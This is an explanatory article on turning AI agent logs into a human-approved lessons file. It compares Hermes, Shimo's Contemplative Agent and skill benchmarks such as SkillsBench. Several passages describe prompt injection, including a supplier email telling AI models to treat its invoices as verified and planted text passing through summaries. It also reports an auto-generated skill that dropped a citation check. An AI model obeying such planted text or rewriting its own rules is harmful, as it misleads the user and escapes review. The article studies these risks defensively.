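The baker's nightly research agent lists anything it considers worth remembering, and she decides what to keep. But if she reads only its suggestions, she relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Human-run distillation starts from the raw logs instead. A person begins a review, compares proposed lessons with what happened in the runs, and approves the ones that later runs will read. (Machine-learning researchers also use "distillation" for training a small model on the output of a large one, which is a different process.)

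### From raw logs to a lessons file

The program first has to keep a log of each run that the agent can't edit. According to Nous Research, Hermes records the text, tool calls and results from each subagent's task in a transcript, and only adds to the end of it. But Hermes deletes transcripts after seven days, and an agent with a command line might be able to alter them before then. The baker should therefore have the program copy each log to a folder that the agent's account can't write to. She needs to keep a log for as long as any lesson depends on it, which also means keeping the customers' emails it contains.

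She then starts a review, perhaps every Sunday evening. A calendar can remind her, but nothing enters the agent's memory unless she acts. If the agent chose when to review, a planted email could prompt it to revise its lessons straight away.

A model can read the logs and draft the lessons, which saves people most of the reading. Because the logs contain strangers' emails, this model is exposed to the same planted text as the agent was. Shimo therefore has a small model without tools read the logs first, and a coding agent that can edit files and run commands works only from the small model's summary. If a planted instruction takes over the small model, it can only produce bad text.

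Shimo's claim that summarising removes the attack is too optimistic. Summarising may remove an obvious command, but Kwon's tests showed that it can also turn a planted rumour into a statement of fact. File permissions would be safer than the written instruction and self-discipline that Shimo relies on to keep the coding agent away from the logs.

The baker looks in the log for the passage that supports each draft. She also checks that the evidence didn't originate with the agent, as it did when the mill's clerk repeated the agent's figure of sixty sacks. She decides when the lesson applies, then accepts, narrows or rejects the draft.

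Finally, the program adds the approved text to a file that later runs can read but not change. The file should be under version control, so that the reviewer can see when a lesson was added and undo it. The program should add exactly the words she approved, rather than have a model rewrite the whole file. Shimo, in *How Ethics Emerged from Episode Logs*, describes a small model that rewrote existing clauses after being told only to add to them. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting old notes caused much of the damage in their tests, so a reviewer should at least see every changed word.

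### A lesson about the mill's bills

Suppose the baker asks the agent at the start of each month how much she owes her suppliers. On 1 September, it searched her mail for "invoice" and found bills from the dairy and a packaging company. It missed the mill's bill, which was in the inbox with the subject "Statement, August", so it reported that she owed the mill nothing. On 1 October, the same search missed the mill's new bill, but the agent found it later in the run and corrected its summary.

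On Sunday, the drafting model reads both logs and proposes this lesson:

> Suppliers use different words for bills. Before reporting what is owed, open every supplier's emails and read every attachment.

This would have prevented the mistake, but the evidence concerns only one supplier. The logs show that the dairy and the packaging company both wrote "Invoice" in their subject lines. Reading every attachment would also make each run slower and expose the agent to more text from outsiders. The baker narrows the draft, and the program saves this entry:

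```text
When checking what we owe the mill, search for "statement" as well as
"invoice". The mill uses "Statement" in the subject lines of its bills.
```

Applies to: the mill only
Evidence: runs of 1 September and 1 October, and the mill's emails
Approved: 4 October
Check again: 3 January
```

The evidence line lets her find the original emails if she later doubts the lesson. If the program had kept only a week of logs, the log of the September run would have been gone by the time the pattern was confirmed in October.

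The model also drafts a lesson that invoices from the packaging company don't need checking. The baker traces this to the small print of an email where the company tells AI assistants to treat its invoices as verified. She rejects the draft because a supplier can't vouch for its own bills. Without the email, the draft would have looked like an ordinary time-saving tip.

Before relying on the mill lesson, she can run the agent twice on a copy of the September inbox, once with the lesson and once without. The agent should find the mill's bill only with the lesson, and its other answers should stay the same. A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because the agent might have found the bill by chance. *MIND-Skill* (2026) points out that a capable agent can succeed despite bad guidance and a weaker one can fail despite good guidance. It describes a different test, in which a model reconstructs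 the original run from the lesson alone. That test can reveal a missing step, but it wouldn't reveal that the lesson applies to too many suppliers.

### Who starts, who writes and who approves

People often call a process "human-run" when a person did only part of it. A person may start a review, write the lessons or approve them without doing the other two.

In Hermes, for example, a user can type `/refine` to have the agent review the conversation and update its memory and skills. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes skills as "procedural memory the agent creates and reuses". Typing the command doesn't mean the user has approved the resulting text. To approve it, the user needs to see the proposed changes before Hermes saves them.

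*Self-Governing Agents*, a blog post by the developer Crosley, describes software that detected repeated workflows and turned them into skills without requiring approval. One skill, for publishing blog posts, overrode three quality rules, and the next day a post went out without a citation check. The software had found calls to citation functions in the log and treated citations as covered, but it had left the check itself out of the skill. A person comparing the skill with the original rules could have noticed the omission. Crosley now requires approval for generated skills and prevents them from changing the rules.

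| Process | Who starts it | Who writes the text | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tool of Hermes's main agent | The agent | The agent | Nobody, unless the user turns on approval |
| `/refine` in Hermes | The user | A model | Not settled by typing the command |
| Crosley's original skill generator | Software | Software | Nobody |
| Lasting rules in Shimo's project | The developer | A small model | The developer |
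| The baker's Sunday review | The baker | A model or the baker | The baker |

Approval matters most for safety, because a model's draft can do no harm until someone allows it into the file. Having the baker write the lessons herself protects less, since she can still get one wrong. Control over when the process starts also matters, because it determines how often she has to review drafts and whether she can concentrate when she does.

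### The Contemplative Agent project

Shimo's project, Contemplative Agent, has an agent that posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The agent at first ran on a model with nine billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. Under the rule described earlier, weak or fading changes can be automatic, but a person must approve changes that last and apply to every run, as well as changes whose quality software can't check.

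The project therefore doesn't deny the agent all control over its memory. Exactly what is automatic varies between Shimo's descriptions. The diagram that accompanies the rule allows automatic changes to skills, but the text beneath it requires approval for them because they affect every session. The article on ethics requires approval even for the general knowledge that the rule treats as safe to update automatically. In the project's later documentation, Shimomoto, in *Contemplative Agent Knowledge Graph*, describes approval as necessary when knowledge moves into the agent's skills, rules or identity, with a named person signing off and an entry in an audit log. (Shimo is the same developer's shorter name.)

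Shimo originally put the stored knowledge directly into the agent's prompt, but when the agent's behaviour changed, nobody could tell which piece of knowledge was responsible. Shimo then let knowledge affect behaviour only through skills that a person had approved. This is a useful compromise because an agent or a model can still collect any number of notes, but later runs don't see them until somebody has checked them.

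The idea that bad knowledge fades by itself is less convincing. Each piece of knowledge has an importance score that falls by 5% a day, so it halves in about two weeks. But Shimomoto later stopped using the score to help choose which knowledge to retrieve, so a low score no longer makes a false item less likely to reappear.

Shimo also tested whether the agent's ethical principles could develop from experience. The small model took about 16 hours to reprocess 17 days of logs from March 2026 and produced 215 pieces of knowledge, 41 of them about ethics. It then proposed changes to the agent's written principles. New knowledge became rarer over time, and Shimo concluded that human approval was limiting how fast the agent could improve. The evidence for this is weak, because the software was also rejecting anything that resembled knowledge it already had, and the agent may have been running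 out of new things to learn on a social network.

Under one of the resulting principles, the agent should return its attention to the present, where "existence manifests as an intrinsic weight felt immediately within every interaction". Shimo considered the changes good, but nobody could check this principle against a log or tell whether the agent was following it. Requiring each lesson to include a situation and an action would have excluded it.

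The project is a helpful example of how to build an approval process, but it provides little evidence of how well such a process works. It involved one developer and one agent using a small model, over about three weeks. Shimo didn't compare the agent with one that had no approval process, and acknowledges that a single case can't support statistical conclusions.

### Curated and self-written skills

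Larger experiments have compared guidance from different sources. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in areas such as natural science, finance and office work, using a program to check each result. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task, with and without curated skills. Every combination did better with the skills, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

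For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. One session looked at the task and wrote the skills without solving it, then a fresh session tried to solve the task with only those skills. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
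| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills in all three cases. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points in the benchmark's first version, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up.

This comparison is closer to one between selected, reviewed guidance and unreviewed guidance than to one between human and model authors. Contributors supplied the "curated" skills from public sources or their own experience, and reviewers selected them for quality. Reviewers spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed the automatic checks, and only 87 of 400 submissions made it into the benchmark. Humans had to write the task instructions, but not necessarily the skills.

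The agent wrote its own skills before anyone had tried the task, so they didn't come from logs of completed work either. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs, chosen for their extreme results, and found that many agents never opened the skills. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the time needed for the task. The average loss therefore reflects these problems as well as bad advice.

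One self-written skill shows how a confident lesson can mislead an agent. The skill stated that measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption, but the researchers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the task itself may have been ambiguous. A reviewer would have needed to find out which unit the file used, not just check that the lesson sounded plausible.

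Even curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to skills that prescribe one correct method without explaining when to use something simpler. Skills with short or medium-length instructions raised the pass rate by 19 to 21.5 points. The longest raised it by 0.7 points, though only five tasks had skills that long. These results support the baker's decision to limit her lesson to the mill and keep it short.

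A lesson is also more useful if the agent doesn't have to search for it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance on these tasks fell substantially when agents had to choose among skills or find them in a large collection. The baker's file is small enough for the program to load in full at the start of each run.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, studied the instruction files that software projects provide for coding agents. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once with no file, once with a model-written file and once with the developers' file.

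| File | Change in success compared with no file | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | −2% | 0.37 |
| Provided by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. Neither result is strong evidence that a file helps or harms the agent. Agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the models' files (p = 0.038), but the advantage is small: 7% according to the paper's introduction, or about 4.4% when calculated from the averages. Both kinds of file also made the agents take more steps and raised the cost of running them, by 23% on average with model-written files and by up to 19% with developers' files.

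The agents generally followed the instructions. They used the software tool uv 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should include only instructions an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project. Because agents follow a file so readily, an unneeded lesson can cause unnecessary work even when it is true.

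The model-written files summarised the project rather than past runs. Using stronger models to write them didn't consistently help, though all the models tested date from 2025. The experiment measured only whether the agents completed tasks, so a file might still be useful if it made the code safer or kept it consistent with the developers' conventions.

### When a model writes better lessons

Some models can write better lessons than people do if they learn from attempts that have been tested. In *Evidence Over Plans* (2026), Zhou, Dong and colleagues gave a strong model up to seven attempts at each of 86 SkillsBench tasks. After each failure, the model received test results and revised its notes. When it succeeded, software extracted the important commands, errors and test results from the logs, and a model turned them into a skill. Seven other models then tried the tasks with that skill,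 with the benchmark's human-written skill, or with no skill.

Most of the seven models did better with the model-written skills than with the human-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 0.52 out of 1 with the model-written skills and 0.47 with the human-written ones. This is evidence against having people write the lessons. But the strong model had practised on the same task that the other models then faced, with an automatic test to check whether it was right, while the human-written skills were meant for a whole class of problems. Zhou and colleagues report that their skills also transfer to related tasks, so practice on the same task may not explain the whole advantage.

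Their results also support keeping the details in a lesson. For most models, skills that compressed the logs more heavily tended to help less. Skills didn't reliably improve with more attempts, and gains became unstable after the third.

*ClawTrace* (2026) reports that CoEvoSkills, a system that refines skills for each task against a checker, achieved a 71.1% pass rate on SkillsBench. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 50.5% average for curated skills because the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains. *ClawTrace* also cites a test in which one compact skill document beat retrieving separate lessons by 13.8 points, so condensing logs doesn't always make them less useful.

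A lesson that reads well may not help, so it needs a good test. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) extracted skills from records of agents clicking and typing on a computer. Most of the groups of actions it found closely matched real skills, but several methods trained to combine them did worse than choosing the most common skill every time. The paper also calls writing skills by hand a practical bottleneck, which is a good reason to let a model write the first draft.

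The baker is in a harder position than Zhou and colleagues, who had an automatic test in their experiment, because she has to judge for herself whether the morning summary was right. A payment reminder from the mill may reveal a missed bill, but she may get no such sign when the agent gives a customer's email too little attention.

None of these experiments measured how well people judge model-written lessons. None had people accept, narrow or reject such lessons over several months and then compared the results with an agent that managed its own memory. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) notes that SkillsBench and some similar benchmarks mainly compare agents with skills to agents without them. The experiments support short, specific and well-tested lessons, but they don't show how well a busy person would maintain them.

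### How much time a review takes

The time this takes depends mostly on how much of the log a person reads. Shimo's agent logged 216 entries in one day. At 20 seconds each, reading them all would take 72 minutes a day, or more than eight hours a week. The baker's agent does much less, and she can have a model draft the lessons. The following estimate for her Sunday review uses assumed times.

| Job | Assumption | Minutes a week |
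|---|---|---|
| Check the drafts against the logs | 5 drafts at 3 minutes each | 15 |
| Read one run's log, chosen at random | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Reread the lessons file | 600 words at 200 words a minute | 3 |
| Total | | 28 |

This comes to about 24 hours a year. The weekly total would be 63 minutes if each draft took ten minutes to check, and more than two and a half hours if each took the 30 minutes that SkillsBench reviewers spent on a submission, though they were reviewing whole tasks rather than single lessons. The estimate leaves out the time it takes to set up the logs and test the lessons.

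Reading one random log is worthwhile because the drafts contain only what the model detected, but she is much more likely to catch frequent problems this way than rare ones. If one run a week went wrong, she would have a one-in-seven chance of choosing its log.

The saving in time disappears if she stops checking properly. Suppose one draft in ten is false, or 26 a year. About five will enter the file if she catches 80% of them, and all 26 will if she approves everything. The earlier results on Claude Code's permission prompts suggest that careless approval is a real danger, even though five drafts a week are far fewer than 50 prompts in a session.

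She can make careless approval harder by having the program show the supporting passage beside each draft and leave the "Applies to" line for her to fill in. She could also have it occasionally include an obviously unsupported draft and, if she accepts it, tell her before anything reaches the file. If she regularly accepts these drafts, she should review fewer lessons at a time. A second person could also check the evidence for lessons about money or permissions, such as who may approve orders.

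People make mistakes even when they read carefully. The baker might misremember an agreement with the mill and change a draft that was right. Checking her changes against a source document would catch some of these errors, and version control would let her reverse the others once she noticed them. She should hold a lesson she writes from memory to the same standard as one the model drafts.

A weekly review also delays useful lessons. If problems are equally likely on any day, the average delay until the Sunday evening review is three days, and the agent may repeat the mistake in the meantime. The baker can add an urgent lesson herself on the day or start an extra review. Both are still slower than letting the agent update its own memory, and may be too slow for work that changes by the hour. For such work, it would be better to give the agent access to a current source, such as the mill's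 delivery timetable, than to store the information as a lesson.

Lessons can also go out of date, so each entry has a date for checking it again. If the mill starts calling its bills "invoices", the extra search will do little harm, but an old delivery deadline could make the baker lose an order. If lessons expire unless she renews them, an outdated one won't stay in the file just because she forgot about it. The program could ask her before removing an important rule, in case it is still correct.

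The file also needs a size limit. If she accepts three 50-word lessons every week and removes none, it will contain 7,800 words after a year and take 39 minutes to reread. With a 600-word limit, the file will be full after four weeks, when it holds 12 lessons. She then has to remove an old lesson for each new one. She should usually delete a whole entry rather than have a model merge several, because a merged entry might lose the words "the mill only".
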